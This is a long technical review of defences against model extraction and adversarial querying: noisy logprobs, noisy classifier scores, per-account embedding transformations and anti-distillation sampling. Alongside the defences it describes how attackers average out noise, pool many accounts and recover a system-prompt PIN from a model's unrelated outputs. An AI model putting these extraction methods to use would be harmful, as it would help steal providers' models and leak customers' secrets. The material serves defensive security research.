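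The experiments do not address the practical difficulty of giving a repeated prompt the same noise. A pseudorandom function gives a completely different result if its input changes slightly, and on an ordinary server the hidden vector can vary slightly depending on the other requests in the batch. A repeated prompt could then get new noise each time, and an attacker could average it out. To prevent this, the provider would have to make its arithmetic exactly repeatable or derive the noise from the text of the prompt, an alternative that Boyle and colleagues mention.

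### What the noise costs

Noise that hid the dimension also made Mistral-7B noticeably worse. Boyle and colleagues' preferred scheme therefore changes the logits before adding noise. It multiplies them by a random factor between 1 and 4, then applies the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ). Softplus leaves large positive logits almost unchanged and squeezes negative ones towards zero. This keeps the tokens in the same order and makes the leading ones less likely to change places when the noise is added.

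The table compares the main versions. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It was computed here by running a larger model, Llama 3 8B, on text generated by Mistral-7B. "Probability moved" is the average share of the probability that moved to different tokens.

| Defence | MMLU | Perplexity | Probability moved | Dimension hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.78 | 3.40 | 0% | No |
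| Add 1 to 25% of logits | 54.61 | 3.73 | 18% | Yes |
| Add Gaussian noise to 25% of logits | 55.28 | 3.58 | 14% | Yes |
| Softplus alone | 57.78 | 3.26 | 48% | No |
| Softplus, then add 1 to 25% | 56.67 | 3.35 | 50% | No |
| Softplus, then subtract 1 from 25% | 56.87 | 3.39 | 49% | No |
| Softplus, then Gaussian noise on 25% | 56.55 | 3.37 | 50% | Yes |

Softplus alone fails because an attacker can reverse it. Adding or subtracting a constant afterwards is not enough, because an attacker can estimate the constant and largely remove it. In one test of this defense, the attack estimated a dimension of about 3,600, which is wrong but close enough to be informative. Only the version with Gaussian noise resisted every attack that Boyle and colleagues tried, and it lowered the MMLU score by 1.23 percentage points.

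The MMLU and perplexity results probably understate the harm to customers. A score on MMLU depends mainly on which answer the model ranks highest, and the perplexity test used text generated at a temperature of 0.1, where the model nearly always picks the most likely token. A scheme can therefore do well on both tests if it preserves the order of the tokens, even if it distorts their probabilities. At a temperature of one, moving half of the probability to other tokens could change the text considerably. The reported logprobs would also be of little use for judging how confident the model was.

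The provider could instead add noise only to the logprobs it reports and generate the text from the exact probabilities. The noise wouldn't affect the quality of the text, but repeated samples would gradually reveal the exact probabilities.

### What remains untested

Boyle and colleagues describe their defences as robust to any attack based on estimating the number of dimensions. Their evidence is that several particular attacks failed, which is weaker than a proof. They tested averaging at only one noise setting. They also tried robust principal component analysis, which is designed for data with a few badly wrong entries, but it did no better than the ordinary attack. They leave further attacks on the softplus scheme to future work.

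The most important gap in Boyle and colleagues' tests may be the number of different prompts. They never analysed more than 10,000 answers at once without first averaging them, so their results don't show how the defence would hold against someone with many more. Every prompt gives some information about the same hidden dimension, and with keyed noise each new prompt comes with new errors. Asking different questions also defeated TableBuilder's repeatable noise. Boyle and colleagues also didn't test whether an attacker could recover part of W without knowing the exact dimension.

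The experiments covered only two models, Mistral-7B and GPT-2, both small by current standards. Adding Gaussian noise to a quarter of the logits raised perplexity by 5% for Mistral-7B and by 64% for GPT-2. The paper reports the quality of the softplus scheme only for Mistral-7B, so it is hard to predict how much the scheme would degrade a large commercial model's output.

It is also unclear how much a provider gains from hiding the dimension. The dimension roughly indicates a model's size, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had extracted. They worried more that someone might extend the attack to the rest of the model, although they saw no obvious way to do so. Finlayson and colleagues consider the leak useful to customers, because the pattern of a model's logits works as a signature. In their tests, an output from one saved version of a small model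 matched that version but not the versions saved just before and after it. A customer could use this to check whether a provider had changed its model without saying so. Noise strong enough to hide the dimension would probably prevent such checks.

### Secrets held in the prompt

Companies that build products on a language model often put private information in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's message. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this information can leak through unrelated answers, and whether adding noise to the logits prevents the leak.

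In one experiment, researchers put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, an open model, and told the model not to reveal it. They asked the model for ten random even numbers. Because the probability of each token depends on all the text before it, the PIN slightly changes how likely the model is to produce each number. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate how likely a given list would be under each possible PIN. One list is only weak evidence, but the evidence adds up over many lists, much as in an averaging attack.

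The researchers discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit. Using about 20 of the remaining lists for each PIN, they identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly, with 10,000 possibilities for each. For 36 of the 50, the right PIN was among their top five guesses.

Other models leaked less in smaller tests with six PINs each, where the attack found one PIN from Phi-3.5-Mini and none from OLMo-2-7B. The attacker also needs the model's weights and must know the system prompt, or something close to it, except for the PIN. When the researchers used a different model to judge Qwen's lists, it was much less accurate than Qwen. At least in its current form, the attack therefore mainly threatens products built on open models.

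To test noise, Bhardwaj and colleagues added fresh Gaussian noise to the logits of the 22 tokens that Qwen uses to write numbers. The table shows how many of six PINs the attack found, and the model's perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text.

| Standard deviation of the noise | PINs found | Perplexity, noise on number tokens only | Perplexity, noise on all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 6 | 8.30 | 8.30 |
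| 2 | 1 of 6 | 8.80 | 19.3 |
| 4 | 0 of 6 | 10.27 | 252 |

Noise on all tokens ruined the model, while noise on the number tokens raised perplexity by 6% or 24%. The effect on the attack is less certain, because the run without noise used 16-bit weights and the runs with noise used 8-bit weights, and this difference might explain part of the result. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not establish that the defence works.

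As a rough check, the attack found 48% of the PINs in the larger test, which used 8-bit weights without noise. At that rate, it would find at most one of these six PINs about 13% of the time by chance, and none about 2% of the time. The stronger noise therefore probably helped, but the result for the weaker noise could easily be luck.

The researchers did not test whether the noise would still work against an attacker who collected many more lists. Perplexity on Wikipedia text is also weak evidence of how well the model would do at arithmetic or bookkeeping, where noise on number tokens would do the most harm. The researchers recommend keeping passwords and similar secrets out of the prompt, which removes the leak that noise only reduces.

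### Which services return logprobs now

The major providers have mostly dealt with these risks by withholding logprobs. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, customers must not request logprobs from its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In the previous generation, customers can get logprobs only with reasoning turned off, and OpenAI lists GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as the models that allow this.

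Support for older models has been uneven. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported that several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned logprobs with reasoning off, but that some of these returned a server error if they requested two or more alternative tokens.

Google has also become more restrictive. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that logprobs worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. A reply confirmed that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intentional. Part of a recent survey is therefore out of date. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) listed Gemini and GPT-4 as returning probabilities for up to 20 tokens and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service for up to five. It listed none for GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude.

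None of the OpenAI, Google or Anthropic documentation cited here states that the company adds noise to logprobs. A provider could add noise without announcing it. If the noise were small, customers might not be able to tell it from the variation that servers produce by accident, but it would also hide little.

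## Noise on classifier scores and embeddings

Someone who wants to get an email past a spam filter needs to know which changes to the email lower its score, not the exact score. The same applies to finding adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. To find one without seeing the model's parameters, an attacker changes an input slightly, asks for the score again and subtracts one score from the other. This is a differencing attack, so the noise has to hide the difference between two scores, which is usually far smaller than the scores themselves.

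### Why small differences matter

Let f(x) be the score that a classifier gives the correct class for an image x, minus the highest score of any other class. The classifier gets the image wrong once f(x) falls below zero. Some attacks estimate how quickly f changes in a random direction u by taking a step of size μ:

(f(x + μu) − f(x))/μ

They combine many such estimates and move the image in the direction that lowers f fastest. Other attacks use random search, trying random changes and keeping only those that lower f.

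Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, measured how small the differences can be by moving images a tiny distance in random directions and recording the change in a class's score. The average change was 0.0002 for a classifier of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes. For a classifier of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they used smaller steps and the average was 0.00000005.

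Fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 rarely changes which class scores highest, but it gives the difference between two noisy scores a standard deviation of about 0.014. That is 70 times the average change for CIFAR-10 and 280,000 times the average change for ImageNet. To shrink the noise to the size of the average change, an attacker would have to average 5,000 answers for each CIFAR-10 image they compare, or 80 billion for each ImageNet image.

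An attacker can make the differences larger by taking larger steps. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed noise that the service adds to the input, where both the noise and the attacker's step change the pixels. They found that how well the defence works depends on the ratio of the noise to the step. When both were 0.01, a standard attack called NES almost never failed against a CIFAR-10 classifier. But larger steps give a cruder estimate of which direction lowers f. In an ImageNet test, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

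### Random noise as a defence

In 2021, three research groups studied fresh noise as a defence against these attacks. Aithal and Li added it to the scores. Qin and colleagues added it to the input, as did Byun, Go and Kim (2021) in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*. The table shows their main results on ImageNet, with success rates averaged over the attacks tested.

| Defence | Standard deviation of noise | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success |
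|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, Byun and colleagues | 0.01 | 76.1% → 75.5% | 88% → 10% |
| Input noise, Qin and colleagues | 0.02 | 74.9% → 73.0% | 92% → 62% |
| Score noise, Aithal and Li | 0.01 | 78%, almost unchanged | 96% → 4% |

Qin and colleagues used more noise than Byun and colleagues but stopped far fewer attacks. This is probably largely because they let the attacker choose the best step size and average up to ten answers per input, although the two groups also tested mostly different attacks. Qin and colleagues argue that earlier work, including Byun and colleagues', overestimated how well small noise protects a model because it ignored larger steps. The same objection applies to Aithal and Li, who ran each attack with its default settings.

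The results also depend on which attacks are tested. Square, a random-search attack, changes whole blocks of pixels at once, which tends to produce larger differences in the score. It still succeeded on about 90% of ImageNet images in Qin and colleagues' test, and neither of the other groups tried it.

Small input noise harms attackers more than customers because most of their queries are near the boundary between two classes. Byun and colleagues found that input noise of 0.01 changed the label for about a quarter of attackers' queries on CIFAR-10, compared with 2% of ordinary images.

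More noise gives better protection if the model can tolerate it. Qin and colleagues combined input noise of 0.05 with adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples. The combination reduced average attack success on ImageNet to 23%, compared with 54% for adversarial training alone. However, accuracy on ordinary images fell to 58.2%, compared with 74.9% for the undefended model.

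When Aithal and Li tested attacks that use scores, they adjusted the noise so that the highest-scoring class never changed. This protects customers who only want the label, but an attacker who uses only the label then faces no noise. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, tested another defence that alters scores without changing the label. Under a label-only attack, a CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 20.4% of images with this defence and 20.5% without it. In their tests of label-only attacks, Aithal and Li let the noise change the label, and noise of 0.01 cut the attacks' success rate to 25% or less.

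The errors also have to be independent. When Aithal and Li used noise proportional to the score, it barely slowed the attacks, as one would expect if correlated errors cancel in a difference. They report that rounding the scores to as few as 2 bits had no effect either, which is surprising because such coarse rounding should make most small differences disappear.

### What averaging achieved

Byun and colleagues argued that averaging repeated answers takes too many queries. They also argued that it can't recover the exact score, because a network's response to input noise is not linear. One of their examples uses the sum of the squares of an image's values as the score. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, input noise of 0.01 makes the average answer about 15 too high.

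This example is less reassuring than it looks because the excess is the same for every image, so it cancels when an attacker subtracts one average from another. In a real network, the bias varies between images and may not cancel completely. But the attacker has to fool the noisy classifier that the service runs, so the average noisy score is probably the right thing to estimate.

Byun and colleagues tested when repeating queries starts to help an attacker. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier using only its output labels, and took the most common label among the repeated answers. Without noise, the attack succeeded on 89.2% of images with 10,000 queries per image.

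| Queries per image | Success without repeats | Success with repeats | Repeats of each query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% | 5 |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% | 5 |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | 34.9% | 10 |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | 46.6% | 20 |

An attacker with few queries does better to use each one for a new step. Above about 50,000 queries, new steps achieve little and averaging becomes worthwhile. If a service limited each account to 10,000 queries, averaging would not help an attacker with one account in this test, but it could raise the success rate of an attacker with 20 accounts from 31.0% to 46.6%.

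Averaging can help even without extra queries. Qin and colleagues gave every attack 10,000 queries per image and compared two versions of each, one that used each answer once and one that averaged ten repeated answers. Averaging helped six of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and four of the seven on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the Square attack's success rate rose from 65% to 83%, while the NES attack did slightly worse, probably because it could take fewer steps. Qin and colleagues emphasise that the gains shrink as the number of repeats grows.

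Aithal and Li accepted that averaging works in theory but considered it impractical. They calculated that with score noise of 0.0001 or more, an attacker could not find the right direction even 70% of the time with any realistic number of repeats. The calculation uses their measurements for very small steps, so it does not rule out averaging in an attack that makes larger changes.

Nguyen and colleagues' later tests show how much the result depends on the attack. They used a CIFAR-10 classifier with input noise that reduced its accuracy on unattacked images from 96.3% to 94.9%. The table shows how often the classifier was still right after an attack with 10,000 queries per image.

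| Attack | No noise | Noise, each answer used once | Noise, ten answers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.1% | 27.1% | 3.2% |
| NES | 16.6% | 58.0% | 78.8% |

Averaging helped the Square attack defeat the defence almost completely but made the NES attack weaker. Since an attacker can choose the method, the result for Square is the better guide to security. Nguyen and colleagues proposed adding the noise inside the network instead. This did better against Square at almost the same ordinary accuracy, but averaging still cut the share of correct answers from 58.4% to 23.1%.

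### Noise that grows with coverage

People who copy an embedding model (also called an encoder) collect embeddings for many varied inputs and train their own model to reproduce them. Each answer is useful even if it is slightly wrong, so a fixed amount of noise affects honest customers and copiers about equally.

Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, tested constant noise on the embeddings from an image encoder. They measured the quality of the embeddings by training a simple classifier on them to recognise CIFAR-10 images. Noise of 0.1 had almost no effect on anyone. Noise of 10 reduced the accuracy of a stolen copy from 65.2% to 36.3%, but it also reduced an honest customer's accuracy from 90.4% to 65.1%.

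Their defence, B4B, relies on a difference in what the two groups ask for. A customer with one task, such as reading house numbers, needs embeddings from a small part of the space of possible embeddings, while someone copying the whole encoder needs them from everywhere. B4B divides the space into 4,096 regions, called buckets, using a hash function that tends to put similar embeddings in the same bucket. It records the share c of buckets that each account has reached, and adds Gaussian noise to that account's embeddings. In the main tests, the standard deviation was

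σ = 10⁻⁶ × (10^(7.5c) − 1)

The noise is 0.0002 when queries have reached 30% of the buckets, 0.006 at 50%, 0.18 at 70% and 1 at 80%. In Dubiński and colleagues' tests, noise of about 0.5 made embeddings useless for classification. The honest tasks they tested reached less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries, while 100,000 varied ImageNet pictures reached about 80%.

With B4B, the honest customer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.2%, almost the same as without the defense. A copy made with 50,000 queries from one account reached 35.7%, compared with 65.2% without the defense. Doubling the number of queries lowered the copy's accuracy to 12.0%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing, because the later embeddings were so noisy.

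The defence relies on honest customers having narrow needs. A company wanting embeddings of a large, varied picture library for its search engine could look the same as someone copying the model. Dubiński and colleagues set the penalty to become severe only at 80% coverage, partly to allow for more complex tasks.

### Transformations that differ by account

An attacker could evade the growing noise by using several accounts and keeping each one's queries to a small part of the embedding space. B4B therefore also gives every account its own fixed transformation of the embeddings. The transformation may shuffle the numbers, add constants at random positions, convert the embedding to binary, or multiply it by a matrix and add a fixed list of numbers (an affine transformation).

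An attacker can average out independent noise across accounts without any preparation, but not when each account's embeddings are transformed differently. Suppose one account receives the embedding (3, 1, 2) as (1, 3, 2) and another receives it as (2, 1, 3). Their average, (1.5, 2, 2.5), is meaningless because each position mixes different parts of the embedding. The attacker first has to send some of the same inputs through both accounts and learn how one set of answers maps onto the other.

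Alignment uses queries that the attacker could have used to collect new embeddings. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with affine transformations and a total of 100,000 queries. With two accounts, the attacker sent the same 10,000 inputs through both. The table's counts of different inputs are based on the assumption that larger groups of accounts also shared 10,000. The last two columns show the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

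| Accounts | Queries per account | Different inputs | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 12.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 50,000 | 90,000 | 39.6% | 23.4% |
| 3 | 33,300 | 80,000 | 33.9% | 21.2% |
| 4 | 25,000 | 70,000 | 34.0% | 21.2% |
| 5 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 32.7% | 29.6% |
| 6 | 16,700 | 50,000 | 26.6% | 24.3% |

Copies made with two accounts scored much better than those made with one account and the same total number of queries, but all were far worse than a copy made without the defence. That copy scored 68.1% on CIFAR-10 and 61.5% on SVHN. Adding more accounts generally made the CIFAR-10 result worse, though the best SVHN result came from five. Dubiński and colleagues note that with ten accounts, alignment would leave no queries for collecting new data.

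That limit follows from the fixed total. An attacker with ten accounts and 50,000 queries on each would still have 40,000 per account after alignment, and the table does not show how well such an attacker would do. The main comparison also has no test of several accounts against the growing noise alone, so it is unclear how much of the protection came from the transformations.

Dubiński and colleagues measured how well the accounts' outputs matched after alignment using cosine distance, which is 0 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 1 for two at right angles. Binary transformations left the largest distance, even with 10,000 shared inputs. They also lowered customers' accuracy the most, from 75.5% to 68.4% on SVHN, whereas affine transformations lowered it by at most about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

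### ADAGE

*ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2026) adapted this design to graph neural networks, which make predictions about items in a network, such as papers linked by shared authors. ADAGE groups the training data into communities of closely linked items and tracks how many communities each account's queries have reached. For embeddings, it uses the same kind of growing noise as B4B. On a network of research papers, the defense cut one copied model's accuracy from 87.3% to 32.0%. Users who asked about only one community typically lost 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy.

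Repeating a query does not raise the noise, because it reaches no new community. Xu and colleagues therefore tested whether an attacker could defeat the defence by averaging the answers to repeated queries. Up to 200 repeats of each query barely helped. At 2,000 repeats, the attacker's copy of the model was only about 14% less accurate than a copy made without the defence, but this took 452,000 queries about 226 papers. To counter averaging, they suggest making the noise repeatable.

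They also tested account-specific transformations. For one model, they report that the cosine distance after alignment fell below 0.2 only when accounts shared more than 80% of the available inputs. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the paper's argument depends on this version.) A distance of 0.2 still corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees between the matched embeddings. The attack that copied an undefended model used at most 25% of the inputs, so alignment needed far more data.

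In tests with 2 to 20 accounts, adding accounts improved the copy only slightly but greatly increased the computation needed for alignment. Xu and colleagues estimate that an attack with 2 accounts took 162 times as much computation as training a new model from scratch, and an attack with 20 accounts took 1,107 times as much.

These ratios would probably look very different for a commercial model. The attack with 20 accounts took a little over six hours, which implies that training the original model took only about 20 seconds. Six hours of computation strongly deters people from copying a model that small, but not from copying one that cost millions of dollars to train. Aligning larger embeddings would take longer, but the time need not increase in proportion to the time needed to train the model.

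### What transformations can protect

The attacker has to align each account's embeddings only once. After that, they can pool the embeddings and average out any independent noise, although errors in the alignment remain. Without noise, 2,049 suitable shared inputs are enough to determine an affine transformation of an embedding with 2,048 numbers, the size used in B4B's main tests. The transformations therefore protect best when each account's query limit is not much larger than the number of queries needed for alignment. If alignment takes 10,000 queries, an account limited to 12,000 adds only 2,000 useful answers, while one limited to 50,000 adds 40,000. Sending the same inputs through many accounts may also help a provider detect that the accounts belong together.

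These transformations may make embeddings less useful to honest customers than the tests suggest. Dubiński and colleagues measured usefulness by training linear classifiers, which can adapt to an affine transformation. But many customers use embeddings for search, which relies on comparing distances, and a general affine transformation changes those distances. Shuffling preserves them within one account. With any of these transformations, though, a company couldn't compare embeddings obtained through two different accounts.

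Classifier scores are harder to transform this way because customers need to know which score belongs to which class. For models that return class probabilities, ADAGE instead swaps the probabilities of the top class and a random class. The chance of a swap is 0.03% when an account has reached 10% of the communities and 50% when it has reached half of them. Xu and colleagues chose this over ordinary noise because moderate noise usually leaves the top class unchanged, and the top class alone is enough to copy a model. To deal with several accounts, they suggest identity checks or making users do more computation for queries that reveal more about the model.

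## Altered text as a defence against copying a model

Someone who distils a language model wants good answers to train on, not a hidden number. The most valuable answers include the reasoning steps the model writes before its conclusion, because a small model learns much more from a worked solution than from the final answer alone.

Customers often want the worked steps too. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a researcher and a copier may ask for the same mathematical proof, and that leaving out steps harms both.

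Simply making a model's text more random makes it less useful to customers before it stops a copy from learning from it. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the reasoning that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote for maths problems. They raised the larger model's temperature to make its text more random. The larger model's accuracy had to fall to 20% before training on its text left the smaller model worse than it was without training. Anti-distillation methods instead look for changes that harm a model trained on the text more than they harm a reader.

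### Antidistillation sampling

Savani and colleagues' method, antidistillation sampling (ADS), changes the probabilities from which the model draws each token. The provider can't know which model a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. The provider calculates which small change to the stand-in's parameters would most increase the stand-in's errors on a set of problems, and saves a second version with that change.

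Both versions then compute a probability for every possible next token. The main model draws each token with a probability proportional to

exp(log p / τ + λ × (log p₂ − log p₁)/ε)

Here p is the main model's probability for the token, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the original and worsened stand-ins, τ is the temperature, ε is the size of the change to the stand-in, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Tokens that the worsened stand-in favours become more likely. Training a copy on them should push it in the same harmful direction.

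With ADS, the larger model could still solve 70% of the problems, but training on its text made the copy worse than it was before training. The copy and the stand-in came from different model families, so the method does not require guessing the copier's model exactly.

Customers lose some accuracy and, at stronger settings, readable reasoning. The reasoning was almost normal in a sample from a setting with 82% accuracy. In a sample from a setting with 71% accuracy, the model repeated the word "fiber" and refused to help with a question about a painter's sales, then answered it correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) also describes reasoning that became incoherent or switched language while the final answer stayed correct. ADS also slows answers, because the stand-in has to run twice for every token.

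### DOGe

*DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) retrains only the model's last layer, which computes the logits. The training is meant to keep the answers correct and to move the token probabilities away from those that small stand-in models would give. The second goal applies only to the reasoning, not to the final answer. The new layer takes no more computation to run than the old one, and a provider can easily swap the two.

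The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a defended 7-billion-parameter model and for two small models trained on its text.

| Test | Defended model | Llama copy | Gemma copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | +1.5 | −12.9 | −22.7 |
| MATH (competition maths) | +0.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | −2.4 | −18.9 | −31.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | −0.1 | −9.0 | −39.0 |

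Li and colleagues trained the defence only on GSM8K problems, so its effect spread well beyond school maths. The baseline for the copies' losses is less clear, because the paper describes it in one place as a copy of the undefended model and in another as the small model before any copying.

The defence also works only within a narrow range of strengths. At a third of the default strength it gave the model only modest protection, and at about three times the default the accuracy of both the model and its copies fell to nearly zero. Li and colleagues describe the defended text as usually coherent but full of doubts and repeated checks, with rare failures in which the reasoning becomes meaningless.

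### Trace rewriting

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, use a second language model to rewrite the original model's reasoning before the customer sees it, without changing the original model or the final answer. They used an automated search to find the rewriting instruction that most reduced the accuracy of stand-in copies. The best instruction was to use obscure, formal and densely technical language.

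The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for models and rewriters of different sizes, given in billions of parameters. The copy is a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

| Model | Rewriter | Model's accuracy, before → after | Copy's accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 120 | 88.8% → 91.6% | 57.7% → 8.6% |
| 7 | 20 | 88.8% → 89.3% | 57.7% → 23.6% |
| 7 | 7 | 88.8% → 88.1% | 57.7% → 30.2% |
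| 120 | 120 | 93.5% → 93.3% | 54.5% → 19.9% |

The model's accuracy rose in the first row because a much larger rewriter corrected its mistakes. A provider defending its best model would have no larger rewriter to use, so the last row better indicates the results it could expect. The provider would also have to pay for a second model to process every answer.

When Ma and colleagues trained the same Llama model on final answers alone, it scored only 5.2% on GSM8K, so a copier gained nothing by discarding the rewritten reasoning. Rewriting by the largest model had therefore removed most, but not all, of the benefit of seeing the reasoning.

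To compare how the methods affect readers, Ma and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rate the reasoning for 150 problems on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Reasoning | Coherence | Naturalness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.97 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Trace rewriting | 3.90 | 3.86 | 3.73 |
| ADS | 3.12 | 2.31 | 2.66 |
| DOGe | 2.91 | 2.03 | 2.26 |

They ran DOGe with its published settings and found long runs of repeated phrases, which suggests that its failures are more common than Li and colleagues thought. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) also reports visible flaws in text from ADS and DOGe. The good scores for rewriting are harder to trust, because the instruction deliberately made the prose technical and obscure to non-specialists. A language model may follow such prose easily, but many customers are non-specialists.

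### Copiers who adapt

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) notes that most studies of these defences assume a copier trains on the text as received. Ma and colleagues did test two ways a copier might adapt, paraphrasing the text and giving more weight to its most informative steps. Both made the copies worse.

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, got a different result with a copier that gives more weight to the most useful answers. Against leading defences, its copies were about 50% more accurate than the usual tests suggest. The copier sent no new queries, so they treat this as a lower bound on what a determined copier could achieve. They also found that rewriting can considerably reduce the quality of the reasoning, which contradicts the ratings above.

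Allouah and colleagues' defence combines the model's probabilities with those of a small stand-in model, and suppresses text to which the main model assigns a much higher probability than the stand-in does. On GSM8K it took about 1.6 times as long as generating text normally, compared with 2.9 times for the strongest earlier defence. The earlier defence gave better protection, but its advantage shrank considerably once the copier adapted. Allouah and colleagues concluded that no method is best on all of protection, speed and text quality.

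A copier can also keep training the copy. Javaheri and colleagues found that further training almost eliminated the harm from mild and moderate ADS. Those settings had reduced the original model's accuracy by 10% and 30% in relative terms, and the researchers think even 10% is probably too much for a commercial service. The strongest setting left lasting harm, mainly because the original model had become very poor.

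*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) concludes that a defence can work against one kind of copier and fail against another. A test that doesn't specify the copier can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is.

### A comparison across attacks

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark that covers six ways of copying a model and ten defences. Three of the defences are ADS, DOGe and trace rewriting. Three others detect suspicious queries, three hide signals in the text that a copy should inherit, and one checks whether a finished model is a copy.

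The copying methods differ in how they choose questions and how they use the answers. SeqKD, the simplest, trains the copy directly on the original's answers to a fixed set of questions. QEDKS starts from a few questions and generates follow-ups. SODA also trains the copy to prefer the original's answers to its own. Model Leeching keeps only the extracted answers. LoRD and GAD compare the two models' outputs in more elaborate ways.

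In the main comparison of attacks, the original was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and the copy started from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Liu and colleagues tested the anti-distillation defences against three of the six attacks, using Qwen2.5 models with 72 and 7 billion parameters. Most experiments used 1,000 questions, four-fifths of them drawn from real users' requests. The table shows each copy's average accuracy on six tests.

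| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

The largest loss was 3.5 percentage points, for ADS against QEDKS. In two cases the copy did slightly better with the defence than without it. Trace rewriting was the most consistent defence, but no copy lost more than 0.8 points to it.

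These losses are much smaller than those in the original papers, possibly because the copies had learned little that a defence could take away. In the tests with Llama models and no defence, SeqKD's accuracy was 60.7% with 100 questions, 61.1% with 1,000 and 60.5% with 10,000. Liu and colleagues don't report how accurate the small models were before copying, so the benefit of copying is unknown. The original papers also concentrated on long mathematical reasoning, which gives these defences more text to alter than ordinary answers do. The benchmark is good evidence that the earlier results don't apply to every kind of copying, but weaker evidence that the defences fail where copying works well.

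Liu and colleagues also tested whether a copier could remove hidden signals by paraphrasing the text or translating it into French and back. Paraphrasing lowered the copies' accuracy by 0.1 to 3.6 points, and translation lowered it by 5 to 11 points. Both methods weakened one of the three signals, which was already faint. Liu and colleagues did not test either method against ADS, DOGe or trace rewriting.

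### Sharing random numbers between accounts

All three anti-distillation defences alter the text that a single customer receives. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) propose LADS, a scheme that instead changes only how the answers to different accounts are related.

Suppose a language model would solve a problem by method A with probability 0.3 and by method B with probability 0.7. The server could draw a random number between 0 and 1 and use method A if the number is below 0.3. Normally it draws a new number for every request. Under LADS, the server groups questions by meaning and counts how many each account has asked in each group. It then uses a secret key to compute the random number from the group and the count.

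| Account's question in this group | Random number | Account 1 | Account 2 | Account 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.64 | B | B | B |
| Second | 0.12 | A | A | A |
| Third | 0.87 | B | B | B |

A customer who asks the same question three times from one account gets three independent draws with the right probabilities, exactly as without the defence. Someone who does this from each of three accounts gets nine answers but only three different draws, because every account gets the same three. Using more accounts therefore doesn't average out the randomness.

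This should also slow down anyone estimating a withheld token probability by counting sampled answers, because extra accounts would repeat the same draws. However, customers who compared their answers could notice the repetition. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who use many accounts for legitimate evaluations would see less variety, and suggest giving them separate access without the shared randomness.

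### What the theory guarantees

Diao and colleagues analyse the gap between a copy's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same source. Suppose a copier has K accounts and collects T answers from each. In the simplest case, where the model generates samples without any question, the upper limit on this gap is proportional to

1/√(KT) with independent answers, or 1/√T with LADS

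With 50 accounts, the limit under LADS is about seven times higher, and adding accounts no longer lowers it. The copier has to get more answers from each account instead. Capping each account's queries would then restrict how much a copier can learn, however many accounts they hold.

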